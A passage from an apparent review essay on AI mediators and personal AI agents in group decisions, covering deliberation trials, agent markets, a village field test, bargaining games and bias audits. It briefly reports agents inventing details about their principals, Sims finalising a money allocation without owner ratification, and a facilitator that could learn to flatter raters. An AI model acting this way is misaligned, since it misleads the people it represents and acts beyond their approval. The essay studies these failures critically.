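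One weakness is that the same language model, Google's Gemma 4, served as both the chatbot and the judge, so its scores may have favoured the kind of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues report that these scores agreed well with those of another Google model and with human checks of 108 messages.

The trial also offers indirect evidence about fair participation. Individual speakers scored higher across the whole range after using the chatbot, whereas reflecting alone mainly raised the scores of those already near the top. A chatbot might therefore help residents who struggle to put an argument together. However, the pattern is descriptive, and higher-quality messages don't guarantee that others will listen.

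Li and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot had changed opinions. Before the discussion, 30 per cent of those who used it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17 per cent of those who watched the video. By the end, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far. On average, participants turned against facial recognition and the Medicaid requirement, and the direction did not differ between conditions. Discussion can therefore move many groups in the same direction without any AI. This makes it harder to conclude that the AI steered participants in the 2024 experiments with the Habermas Machine, where several groups also moved in the same direction.

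The groups did not have to decide anything, so the trial did not test whether better arguments lead to better decisions. The chatbot's job was closer to the private conversations that human mediators have beforehand, which Bergen and Kraus also tried to automate, and it did not mediate between the members. The evidence therefore applies mainly to that earlier stage.

### AI members and simulated lawmakers

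Two other studies provide less direct evidence. One involved real people and an AI that did not act as a mediator. In the other, an AI mediated between simulated politicians.

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 24 that had to develop a common description of an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, the members worked in random pairs. Each member described the shape, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers varied how many of the 24 members were AI agents and measured how similar everyone's descriptions were in the last round.

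| Share of AI members | Similarity compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5 per cent | 8 per cent higher |
| 33.3 per cent | 23 per cent lower |
| 50 per cent | 15 per cent lower |
| 75 per cent | about 4 per cent higher |

Groups with a few agents settled on the kind of description people tend to use, such as a sitting rabbit. When agents made up 75 per cent of the group, it settled on their style, a list of triangles and squares, and the people agreed less with the final description. Two groups could therefore reach a similar level of consensus on very different descriptions.

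The agents had an advantage because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less. Agents told to stick more firmly to their own wording had more influence over the group's ideas, but the group agreed less. With a weaker model, the agents had less influence and agreement recovered. The condition with the fewest agents had only three, in a single group of 24, so some differences between conditions may just be differences between particular groups.

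Chen and colleagues point out that their agents did not mediate or facilitate. They didn't choose the options, summarise the discussion or speak to everyone at once. The study applies more to a meeting where some residents send personal agents in their place. It is relevant to a mediator only as a warning that, even when agreement is high, it may be hard to tell whose ideas the group adopted.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes an AI mediator with a role much like that of the Habermas Machine. Gudiño-Rosero built AI agents to represent Swiss lawmakers, based on their speeches, votes and other records from 2003 to 2023. For each of 12 legislative projects, the mediator read the positions of agents from one party and wrote four short statements meant to bridge their differences. The agents commented on the statements, and the researcher converted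 each agent's verdict into a rating from 1 to 5. The mediator kept the statement with the highest average rating and used the comments to write four more, for a total of five rounds.

The measure of success was coverage, the share of a party's factions that gave a statement an average rating of at least 3.75. Each faction counts equally, so a statement that satisfied factions of five and four agents but not two factions of two agents each would have 50 per cent coverage. The same agents also rated the party's official press release on the project.

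The mediator's statements often covered more factions than the press releases did, mainly for parties of the left and centre. That might reflect a political lean in the model, but press releases from other parties could also have been harder to beat. The mediator also had an advantage because it revised its text in response to the agents that judged it, and because press releases are usually written to win over voters rather than to represent every faction. No lawmaker rated the statements, so the simulation is a cheap way to test a redrafting method but provides little evidence about whether real politicians would accept the result.

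### Why the Habermas Machine did better

Groups became less divided in the 2024 experiments with the Habermas Machine, while the charity experiment found no extra agreement. These experiments and the two other trials with real discussions differ in almost every part of their design.

| Experiment | Task | Exchange between people | Time | The AI's job | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Political questions | Private writing | About 15 minutes per question | Drafts statements | Human drafts, or only reading opinions |
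| Charities | Dividing money | Live chat | 5 minutes | Facilitates | The same chat without AI |
| Hiring | Finding the best candidate | Live chat | Median of 7.7 minutes | Facilitates | The same chat without AI |
| Reflection | Contested policies | Live chat | 7 minutes alone, then 10 together | Prepares each person | Reflecting alone, or a video |

The lack of live conversation probably explains much of the difference, because it made the group statement people's main way to find out where they might agree. The AI only had to improve on reading a few opinions in silence, whereas in the charity experiment it had to improve on a conversation that already brought people much closer together.

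The task matters too. The charity groups had little to disagree about and a financial reason to agree, whereas the 2024 groups discussed immigration, Brexit and taxes. The hiring trial supports this explanation, because only half of its groups without a facilitator voted unanimously, and the AI increased agreement. But that trial also used a different model and a more elaborate system for deciding when the AI should speak, so the task may not be the only reason its result differed.

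Drafting may be more powerful than facilitating, because a draft gives people something definite to accept or criticise, whether a person or an AI writes it. But drafting is only valuable when the text is hard to write, such as a paragraph on asylum that five strangers will sign, and not when anyone could propose the answer in a chat, such as a 40/30/30 split.

A discussion longer than five minutes might give a facilitator more chances to help, but time alone is a poor explanation because the hiring groups benefited even though they typically talked for less than three minutes longer.

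### The experiment that would decide

Researchers could separate these explanations by running the charity task and a contested local question side by side, with no bonus for agreeing. They would randomly assign groups of three to one of five arrangements:

- Members write privately and read one another's opinions.
- Members write privately, then criticise and vote on an AI's draft.
- Members chat without an AI.
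- Members chat with an AI facilitator.
- Members chat, then criticise and vote on an AI's draft.

Half the groups in each arrangement would have five minutes and the other half twenty. If the drafting itself makes the difference, a draft should increase agreement after a chat as well as after private writing. If the Habermas Machine mainly made up for the lack of conversation, a draft should help the people who wrote privately and add little for those who chatted. If the charity task was too easy, a facilitator should help on the contested question but not on the charity task. If the discussions were too short, the benefit should appear only in the twenty-minute groups.

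The researchers would need about 175 groups per arrangement for each task to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two arrangements. That would require 1,750 groups in total, or 5,250 people, slightly fewer than took part in the 2024 study. Effects that appear only in the longer discussions would be harder to detect, because only half the groups would have longer discussions.

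The same experiment could measure the other outcomes. Researchers could give each member one true fact about costs that the others lack, then count how many groups used all the facts. Participants would rate the process before learning which arrangement others had, and researchers would track who spoke and whose proposals survived.

To test for steering, researchers would use models from at least two companies and compare the average decision in each arrangement. They could look for shifts in the first half of the groups, record the direction of each, and test only those predictions in the second half. If the women's fund lost money again in the second half, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

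## Whether agents loyal to individuals serve the group

If each of the twelve households had an agent that understood its principal perfectly and always put his interests first, the courtyard would probably benefit from more trades but suffer when shared work needed doing. A commuter's agent would buy the garage only if the commuter gained, and the owner's agent would sell only if the owner gained, so more such deals should leave more people better off. But when the courtyard needed weeding, two loyal agents would each keep their own principal at home. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), a position paper, argues more generally that an individual can follow a specification of good behaviour perfectly and still take part in collective dynamics that cause harm.

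Krier's essay proposed constant bargaining between agents but did not test the idea. Researchers have since let agents trade, arrange introductions and hand out money on behalf of real people. These trials had many problems, and better software would fix only some of them.

### A market where only the agents haggled

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long second-hand market that Anthropic ran among 69 employees of its San Francisco office. In December 2025, the company's AI model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each had $100 to spend. The employees' agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without asking anyone for approval. The employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

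The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought its volunteer a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Most volunteers said they would take part again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market, but nobody carried out the deals made in them. In the real market and one of the copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two copies, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants learned about this only at the end.

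People represented by the stronger model, Opus, did better than people represented by Haiku. In the mixed markets they completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given that the median price was only $12. One seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 when represented by Haiku and $65 when represented by Opus. Because the comparison uses the same items across markets, the differences can't be explained by Opus users owning nicer things. However, Anthropic warns that Opus agents may also have found better trading partners, which would inflate the estimates.

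A higher price moves money from one employee to another, so these differences alone don't show that the group lost anything. Weaker agents didn't clearly reduce trade either. Of the 782 deals across the four markets, 186 were in the real one, so the three copies averaged about 199. Anthropic had no market in which employees haggled in person, so it is unknown whether they would have done better that way.

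### Paying for a better agent

The price figures do suggest a way the group could lose. Suppose a stronger agent costs an extra $1 per deal and the two price effects add up. The table shows each side's gain or loss, seller first, compared with a deal in which both use the weaker agent.

| | Buyer keeps the weaker agent | Buyer pays for the stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller keeps the weaker agent** | 0, 0 | −2.45, +1.45 |
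| **Seller pays for the stronger agent** | +1.68, −2.68 | −0.77, −1.23 |

Each side does better by paying for a stronger agent, whatever the other side does. If both pay, the price rises by only 23 cents, and both are worse off than if neither had paid. This is the same problem as in the weeding game, except that here an AI company collects fees. This calculation leaves out any new deals that stronger agents find, and two extra deals per person could easily be worth more than the fee. But some of those deals may have gone to an Opus user instead of a Haiku user.

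The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average fairness rating was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Participants also ranked their results from all four markets after seeing them side by side. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one. With so few people, only a split of about 20 to 8 would have been statistically significant, so the ranking is weak evidence that they couldn't tell the difference. Outside an experiment, though, people don't see what a better agent would have got for the same item.

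These participants volunteered, worked together and were spending their employer's money. Anthropic also tested its own models, and because it sells both, it has a commercial interest in finding that the stronger one wins. But independent simulations support the finding. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), agents bargained over consumer goods, and larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers. The seller's model mattered more, since changing the buyer's model against one fixed seller altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against the equivalent buyer altered it by up to 14.9.

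*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining between firms in a supply chain. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took a larger share of the profit than the weaker GPT-5-mini, whether it was buying or selling, mainly because it held out longer. Unevenly matched pairs still captured nearly as much of the available profit as evenly matched ones, so the inequality would not show up in the market's total profit. When the models came from different companies, the more capable one did not always get the larger share.

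Skill at instructing an agent may be another source of inequality. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, found that people differ considerably in "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue one's actual goals. Anthropic found little sign of such inequality. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices, and buyers who asked for it paid no less than others. The two results are in some tension, but asking for aggression is a rather narrow test of how well someone can instruct an agent.

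### A village with 239 agents

The employees' agents did one simple job for a week. A longer trial ran in June 2026 at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village in northern California where hundreds of people live and work together. The organisers offered residents personal agents that could read the village calendar, sign them up for events and negotiate with other agents about whether two people should meet. Kosters, Law and Vendrov (2026), in *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, report that residents used 239 agents and sent them 4,866 messages, about 20 per agent. Most early questions were practical, such as where dinner was.

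Residents seeking introductions told their agents what they were hoping for, such as a co-founder or a home for an 85-pound dog. A matching system found 9,688 possible connections, and the agents negotiated over them. The system showed people 572 of these, and in 147 cases both sides accepted and started chatting. For accepted connections, the agents typically agreed in 4.9 seconds, while the two people took 20 hours from discovery to both saying yes.

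With the agents, searching and vetting took residents almost no effort, as Krier hoped, but each meeting still took up two people's time. Vendrov's notes from the opening week describe overflowing schedules. A single talk left him with four or five requests to meet, and although each meeting might have been worthwhile, just finding times for them was a chore. The agents also drew on a shared supply of credits that paid for the language models, so one resident's busy agent could leave fewer credits for everyone else.

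Some agents didn't know their principals well. One early tester praised the setup, then found that their agent had invented details about them in a summary. Other agents attributed made-up ideas to their principals. Such errors could do more harm in a negotiation than in a private chat, because other agents would act on them and the principal might never see the exchange.

Sometimes the agents helped residents find a common purpose. One resident told an agent that they wanted to organise a trip to the coast, and the agent mentioned it to other people's agents. Eventually someone whose agent had passed on the idea created a group for it. Kosters and colleagues suggest extending this to conditional promises, such as hosting a dinner only if six others want to come. That could help with the courtyard lamp, since each neighbour could promise to pay only if the other did.

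### Ten thousand dollars and no ratification

The village also let AI personas, called Sims, divide $10,000 of community money. Residents used their agents to create 82 Sims, each with a set of values and a manner of speaking. The 35 proposals included filament for 3D printers, a sauna, a trauma-imaging study and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets.

The Sims allocated the money in ten rounds of $1,000. In each round, every participating Sim gave written reasons and a curve showing how much good it expected each additional sum to do. For the printers, for example, the first $200 might buy filament that everyone needs, while the next $200 might buy filament that would go unused. A program combined the curves into an allocation, which went into a public ledger.

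None of the Sims' owners confirmed the allocation before it was final. Kosters and colleagues say that people would need ways to authorise, inspect, correct and withdraw such decisions when more is at stake. They also worry that people represented in this way would read fewer proposals and hear fewer opposing arguments, a concern that critics of AI mediation have raised about civic life in general. One owner said their Sim "did vote pretty much how I would have", and another liked theirs but corrected one vote. Two remarks are too few to show how well the 82 Sims represented their owners. The organisers could easily have tested this by asking the owners to divide the same $10,000 themselves and comparing the two results.

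### What the village can and cannot show

The village had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 147 pairs would have met anyway. Residents shared meals and had moved to the temporary village for a month to meet one another. The crowded schedules may also be normal for such an event. The organisers wrote the report themselves, and an unusual number of residents built software for fun.

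A trial like this can still show that something is possible, such as helpful agents exhausting a pool of credits, because one case is enough. The organisers' account of failures is probably also more reliable than their account of successes, because they had little reason to invent failures. But readers can't tell from a list of incidents how common they were, or whether the village was better off with the agents.

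The plan made before Edge Esmeralda (2026) began included surveys at the start and end, hypotheses registered in advance, and written predictions "so we can be wrong in public". One prediction was that people with active agents would make more new acquaintances than people whose agents were inactive. The July report, which calls the village "an initial field test", does not test this. Even if it had found a difference, the agents might not have caused it, because sociable people may be more likely to use one.

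Randomly switching off introductions for half the residents would deal with that problem but create another, because those residents would still hear from people whose agents were making introductions. A cleaner test would switch the system on and off for the whole village in different weeks. For the next village, the organisers want to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents and ratified by people, and a mixture.

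### Advisor, coach or delegate

Controlled comparisons are easier in a laboratory game. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had 243 people play one in groups of three. Each player starts with coloured chips and is told privately how much each colour is worth to them. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, and both value green at 50 cents, swapping one blue for one green earns the first player 30 cents and the second 40. Players take turns proposing swaps, and the game ends after nine proposals. Each person's bonus depends only on their own gains.

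Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could ignore the help on any turn. Afterwards they said which kind they would choose for another game. The table's last column compares the group's total gains with those of earlier groups without AI, in percentage points of the largest possible total.

| | What the AI did | Players who would choose it | Change in group gains |
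|---|---|---|---|
| **Advisor** | Suggested a move the player could change | 44% | +0.6 |
| **Coach** | Commented on the player's own move | 15% | +2.6 |
| **Delegate** | Made the move, with no veto | 19% | +8.4 |

The remaining 21 per cent wanted no AI. The most popular mode had no measurable benefit for the group, and only access to the delegate seemed to help. That gain had a p-value of 0.033, or 0.10 after correcting for the three modes tested, so it is suggestive at best. The groups without AI came from an earlier study with shorter sessions and base pay of $4 instead of $10, so differences between the two samples may explain part of the gain.

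Zhu and colleagues think people made poor use of good advice. Offers proposed with AI help created more value than offers people made alone, though the difference was statistically significant only in the advisor games. Players changed 29 per cent of the advisor's suggested offers, more often making them smaller than larger, and about 70 per cent of coached players left their offer unchanged. They may have been short of time, because the AI took about ten seconds of a 60-second turn.

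This explanation accounts for less than it seems to. Players accepted 158 AI-assisted offers in the advisor games, worth 3.20 on average, and 160 in the delegate games, worth 3.29. Offers that people made by hand differed more, averaging 2.68 in the advisor games and 3.11 in the delegate games, where there were also more of them. These figures imply that nearly nine-tenths of the delegate's advantage over the advisor came from trades that no AI had proposed.

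Players who never used the delegate to make an offer gained 21.6 per cent more than players in the earlier games without AI, and slightly more than those who did use it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that bold offers from delegates may have taught other players to trade more boldly. If the effect is real, an agent loyal to one player also helped the others. But good bargainers may have chosen not to use the delegate, and the result is not statistically significant after correction. Players also didn't know which offers came from an AI, and some might have refused those offers out of suspicion if they had known.

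### The same game with machines on every side

Those groups without AI came from an earlier study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025). It compared 216 people with two language models and a purpose-built statistical agent. The agent starts by assuming that all the values a chip could have to the other players are equally likely. When someone accepts or rejects an offer, it rules out the values that don't fit that response. It then proposes the swap with the best combination of profit for itself and chance of acceptance.

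In the game with three colours of chip, people captured 59 per cent of the possible gains and OpenAI's GPT-4o captured 62 per cent. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, even though they were anonymous and could have been greedier without harming their reputations. GPT-4o offered more than it asked for, and the other copies of GPT-4o accepted. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, with 42 to 45 per cent across the versions of the game. The statistical agents asked for more than they gave and were often refused, but they still produced the largest total gains, at 74 to 80 per cent.

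This result supports Krier's view, because the most self-interested proposers made the group richest. But it depends on the rules of the game. Every swap needs both parties' consent and leaves the third player's chips alone, so no agent can profit by making someone else worse off. The ball games are different, because the family gains while people outside the deal have to put up with the noise.

Qian and colleagues never mixed the types of player, so a generous model only played with other generous models. Had GPT-4o faced the statistical agent, its habit of giving chips away could have left its principal worse off. Zhu and colleagues' later experiment did mix people and AI, and its delegates don't seem to have exploited anyone, but the researchers did not directly measure how evenly each trade split the gains. We also can't learn much from either study about trading when one person has a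 far better agent than the rest.

### Barter as the numbers grow

Both games had three players, while Krier imagines thousands of agents. In a blog post, Imas and Krishnan describe a simpler experiment in which they increased the number of agents. Each agent starts with one good and wants a different one. It can take one action per round, and it succeeds if it ends up with the good it wanted.

Barter worked with few agents, but with 8 to 12, fewer than half succeeded. One reason is that the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents, from one pair for two agents to 66 for twelve. Another is that two agents rarely want each other's goods. Suppose Ana has a ladder and wants a bicycle, Ben has a bicycle and wants a drill, and Carla has a drill and wants the ladder. No two of them can swap and both get what they want. Ben has to trade his bicycle for the ladder, which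 he doesn't want, and then trade the ladder to Carla for her drill. Twelve people in a single circle like this need at least eleven swaps in a suitable order.

A central planner helped slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs did little, and no IOU circulated as money, although the agents could explain in conversation why money would help. When Imas and Krishnan gave them an exchange with money, where they could post bids and offers, all the agents got what they wanted. With eight agents, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23.

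Clever agents therefore still need institutions, at least for now. But the planner's poor results reflect the limits of these agents more than those of planning. Since everyone succeeded with money, the wants must have been compatible, and a short conventional program that knew them all could have handed each good to the right agent.

The exchange also worked because each good had one owner and one eventual user. If the courtyard is quiet in the afternoon, it is quiet for every bedroom, so the nurse can't buy quiet for hers alone. Residents would have to agree on a price together, and each would have a reason to exaggerate, as the ten owners did when bargaining with the developer.

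### What better agents would cure

Better agents should make several of these failures rarer. The invented biographies and the failed barter look like shortcomings of particular models. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that bargaining agents often worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, then failed to build their offers around it, which also looks like a shortcoming of particular models. The second snowboard is slightly different, because even a better agent would need somebody to mention the first one, and a ten-minute interview leaves a lot out.

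Giving everyone the same excellent agent would remove both the unfair prices that Opus sellers got from Haiku buyers and the reason to pay for an upgrade. People would still differ in their budgets and in what they can fall back on if talks fail. Identical agents also tend to make identical choices, which could create a new problem. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose between two roads. When one added sentence warned that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, journeys averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people, who took the road the agents were avoiding.

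Here each agent tried to do its best for one traveller, but travellers without an agent arrived sooner. The remedy seems to be for agents to choose differently from one another. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that groups completed more jobs when each agent received its own number than when all received the same one, although the overall rate at which they chose each option hardly changed. A good enough agent might learn to choose at random without being told, so this failure may not last.

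Shared supplies are a harder case. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes how one agent can meet its need by withdrawing from an energy reserve, while many similar withdrawals leave the group short. The village's credits worked much like this. Suppose the twelve households' agents share a monthly supply, and a request worth €2 to the nurse today uses a credit that will be worth €5 to some household at the end of the month. There is a one-in-twelve chance that the household will be hers, so the request costs her about 42 cents on average, and her loyal agent makes it. If all twelve agents do this once, each household gains €2 but loses an average of €5.

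A better agent would calculate this more accurately and still make the request. Supporters can answer that excellent agents would foresee the shortage and agree on a quota. They might, but each would have a reason to overstate how many credits its principal needs, and a quota works only if something enforces it. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that more sophisticated agents can do worse as a group when capacity is scarce. But it tested groups of seven very small models from older families such as GPT-2, so its results are weak evidence about current agents.

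Nobody has run an experiment with agents known to be excellent. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group, but concedes that none of the studies it cites first established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The argument that some failures would remain even with excellent agents therefore rests mostly on theory. That theory is strong for the weeding and garage cases because it assumes players who never make mistakes. A binding agreement would solve the weeding problem, but Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that in cases like the garage, even perfect bargainers will miss some worthwhile sales unless an outsider puts in money.

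The ball games affect the people in the next building however good the residents' agents are. An excellent agent for the family would get the hours the family wants from the nurse at a fair price, and would have no reason to consult the neighbours. The neighbours could have agents too, but those agents would have nothing to bargain with until somebody decided that the neighbours have a right to quiet.

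## Whether a mediator's influence can be detected and contested

The easiest way to check an AI mediator is to ask the residents afterwards whether they were satisfied, but each resident sees only one outcome. Even if the nurse likes the plan, she can't know whether she would have got quieter afternoons without the AI. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, participants tended to prefer the rounds with an AI facilitator, although some of the money went to different charities in those rounds.

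Satisfaction is an even weaker check when developers train the mediator to produce it. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes a facilitator that learns from participants' survey answers. A language model traces every complaint and low rating to the messages that prompted it and identifies what went wrong. This may well produce a better facilitator, but its later ratings mainly show that the training raised satisfaction, which flattery would also do. Garcia Ayala and colleagues describe a commercial version of the problem, in which an AI whose company earns a fee per agreement may end up favouring whichever side can settle fastest.

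### Running the same dispute again

An auditor can run an AI mediator on the same dispute many times from scratch, changing one detail, such as the order of the residents' opinions, to see whether its draft changes. A human mediator can't be tested this way because they would remember the dispute.

The drafts will differ somewhat anyway, because language models choose their words partly at random, so the auditor has to measure that variation too. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) offers a useful design. A model answers a yes-or-no question and can then revise its answer. Sometimes nobody disagrees with it, sometimes an anonymous opponent gives the opposite answer, and sometimes the prompt calls that opponent an expert. The opponent never offers evidence. If, for example, the model changed its answer 10 per cent of the time with no opponent, 18 per cent with an anonymous one and 30 per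 cent with an expert, random drift would account for 10 points, anonymous disagreement would add 8, and the word "expert" would add another 12.

In the courtyard example, an auditor could attribute the same objection to the retired teacher in half the runs and to the chair of the residents' association in the other half. If the objection gets into the draft about half the time, then with 200 runs of each version, a difference of more than about 10 percentage points between the two versions is unlikely to be chance. The auditor should test the order of opinions in the same way, because *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists it among the systematic biases in AI summaries.

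An auditor can mirror the dispute to detect a mediator that favours playgrounds no matter who asks for one, which changing names would not expose. If seven households want a playground and five want a garden, the mirrored version has seven for the garden and five for the playground. An AI that picks the playground in 90 per cent of the original runs, but the garden in only 60 per cent of the mirrored ones, probably leans towards playgrounds. The auditor has to write equally good arguments for both sides, which is difficult.

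To test whether the AI favours fluent writers, the auditor can reword an opinion in clumsier English. A person should do the rewording, because language models tend to shift an opinion when they edit it.

### Models that lean the same way

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured that tendency in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They instructed nine models from five families to turn people's arguments and posts on 13 contested topics into new posts while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. A set of classifiers scored the original and new texts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). On average, one of Google's Gemma 3 models made posts about abortion, feminism and climate change more favourable and posts about atheism less favourable.

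Models from different families mostly leaned in similar directions, possibly because they were trained on much the same internet text. This makes it less useful to check for bias by running several models on one dispute and comparing their drafts. If five models all propose a playground, they may share a lean. Asking a model for its opinions is not a reliable check either, because the models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with the lean of their edits. On atheism, their stated opinions were favourable, but their edits shifted posts against it.

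Disagreement between models is more useful, because people can use it to choose which cases to check. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), three models grade exams and then discuss the grades. Discussion narrowed the differences between them, but each model kept some of its usual strictness or leniency. The researchers therefore send an exam to a person if Claude and GPT-5 differ by more than one point out of 20, or if Gemini is more than two points from the midpoint of their grades. This rule flags about 3 per cent of exams. A council could likewise send a dispute to a human mediator if the models' drafts differ by more than, say, an hour on when ball games should end.

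### How a small lean could grow

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when people keep reading one another's opinions through an AI. Opinions again run from 0 to 1, and in each round every person updates theirs:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the edited opinions they read.

The number λ measures how stubborn people are. In the simplest version, the AI turns an opinion x into m × x + (1 − m) × ν, where ν is the position that the AI treats as neutral. A value of m close to 1 means a light edit. If everyone is equally stubborn and has equal influence overall, the group's average opinion eventually shifts by

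B × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)),

where B is the average shift from editing everyone's original opinion once.

For example, suppose average support for the playground is 0.40, with ν = 0.60 and m = 0.9. One edit raises the average by 0.02. If people give their original opinion a weight of only 0.1, the average ends up 0.095 higher, nearly five times as much, because each round adds another small increase. If they give it a weight of 0.6, the average rises by about 0.013, less than from a single edit.

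The researchers then simulated opinions on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, basing the AI's edits on how Gemma had changed real posts. When 60 per cent of users relied on the AI, the long-run shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was largest when the public was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. Nobody has measured this growth in bias among real users, who might learn to discount polished posts. A single residents' meeting has too few rounds for the bias to grow much, so the simulation is relevant mainly to the worry that one AI's framing could become entrenched across many groups.

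### Tracing a bias to one line of a prompt

Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited the "Explain this post" button on the social network X, which uses the AI model Grok to add context to a post. They ran 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion through Grok five times each, using the prompt that X had published. Each response contained three claims, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified all 1,170 claims as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

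When a post was pro-choice, 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported it and 10 per cent opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most claims supported it and only 4 per cent opposed it. After allowing for repeated measurements of the same posts, the researchers estimated that a claim was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one. The plausible range was wide, from 9 to 38 points.

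The prompt has four guidelines, so the researchers removed them one at a time and repeated the test. One guideline calls for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for unapologetically bold). It accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and without it they found no statistically significant lean. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so a careful reader of the prompt might have been suspicious but could not have known its effect.

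The posts dated from 2016 and covered one topic, and an AI did the classifying. The audit measured what Grok wrote, but not whether readers changed their minds.

### What access an audit needs

The researchers needed the exact prompt and a way to send the model about 2,000 requests, but not its training data or access to its inner workings. If X had kept the prompt secret, outsiders could still have collected explanations and measured the lean, but could not have traced it to one guideline.

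An AI mediator usually has more parts. To audit something like the Habermas Machine, a researcher would also need the model that predicts rankings and the rule that picks a winner. The operator would have to record which version of each part it used, because a later update could remove or add a bias. Invented opinions are good enough for most tests, which protects the residents' privacy. But to check the draft the nurse actually received, someone the residents trust would have to see what they wrote.

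Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that European law would secure this access. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their models, but it is unclear whether they must test whether a model tends to shift opinions, or disclose that it does. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. A mediation service for residents' associations is unlikely to be that large, so a council that wants an audit should write the access into its contract.

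### How many groups a comparison needs

Rerunning a dispute through the AI shows how its text changes, but only comparing mediated groups with unmediated ones can show whether the AI changes what people decide.

Say each group decides what share of a budget to spend on a playground, and the AI shifts that share by five percentage points. Assume that the share varies between groups with a standard deviation of 20 points. With *n* groups of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 20 × √(2/n). For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the shift must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving

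5 = 2.8 × 20 × √(2/n)

gives *n* = 251, so the researchers need 251 groups with the AI and 251 without it. The answer depends heavily on the assumed variation.

| Standard deviation between groups | Groups of each kind to detect 5 points | Groups of each kind to detect 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 63 | 251 |
| 20 points | 251 | 1,004 |
| 30 points | 565 | 2,258 |

Filling 502 groups would take about 1,500 people at three per group, or about 6,000 at twelve. Zaghouani, who has proposed a trial of accountable AI deliberation, plans for 150 participants per condition and seems to treat their answers as independent. If they met in groups of five, and answers within each group correlated at 0.5, those 150 people would provide only as much information as 50 independent participants.

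No residents' association could run such a test on its own decision. The company that supplies the mediator could run one before selling the product, or a city could randomly choose which of several hundred associations get the AI first. Whoever runs the test should compare the spread of decisions as well as the average, since an AI that pushed half the groups towards playgrounds and half away from them would leave the average unchanged.

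### Putting disagreement on the record

Even a good audit only describes a mediator's behaviour across many cases, but the nurse may have to respond to one bad draft this evening. She could vote against it, but her neighbours would learn more from a minority report, which attaches her objections to the final text.

Some systems already treat disagreement as a result worth reporting. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes one for policymakers in which AI agents play the people a policy would affect. The software picks the stakeholders and gives each a set of values. The agents then debate under formal rules. An agent that objects to an argument must quote it, and the objection stands if no one answers it. The final report evaluates each position under several value systems, and the debate may end without agreement.

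The designers tried three uses, one of which replays past policy debates with web searches limited to earlier dates, but they give no figures for how well the system did. They warn that its output is not a public consultation. They also note that if the original list of stakeholders leaves out a group, as it might the people in the building next door, later stages cannot recover that group's views.

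*EJAI* (2026) applies a similar idea to disputes over data centres. Two AI personas get the same evidence, one responds to the other, and the system summarises their exchange in a matrix. In both systems the disagreement is between simulated people, so a courtyard version would have to use the residents' own words.

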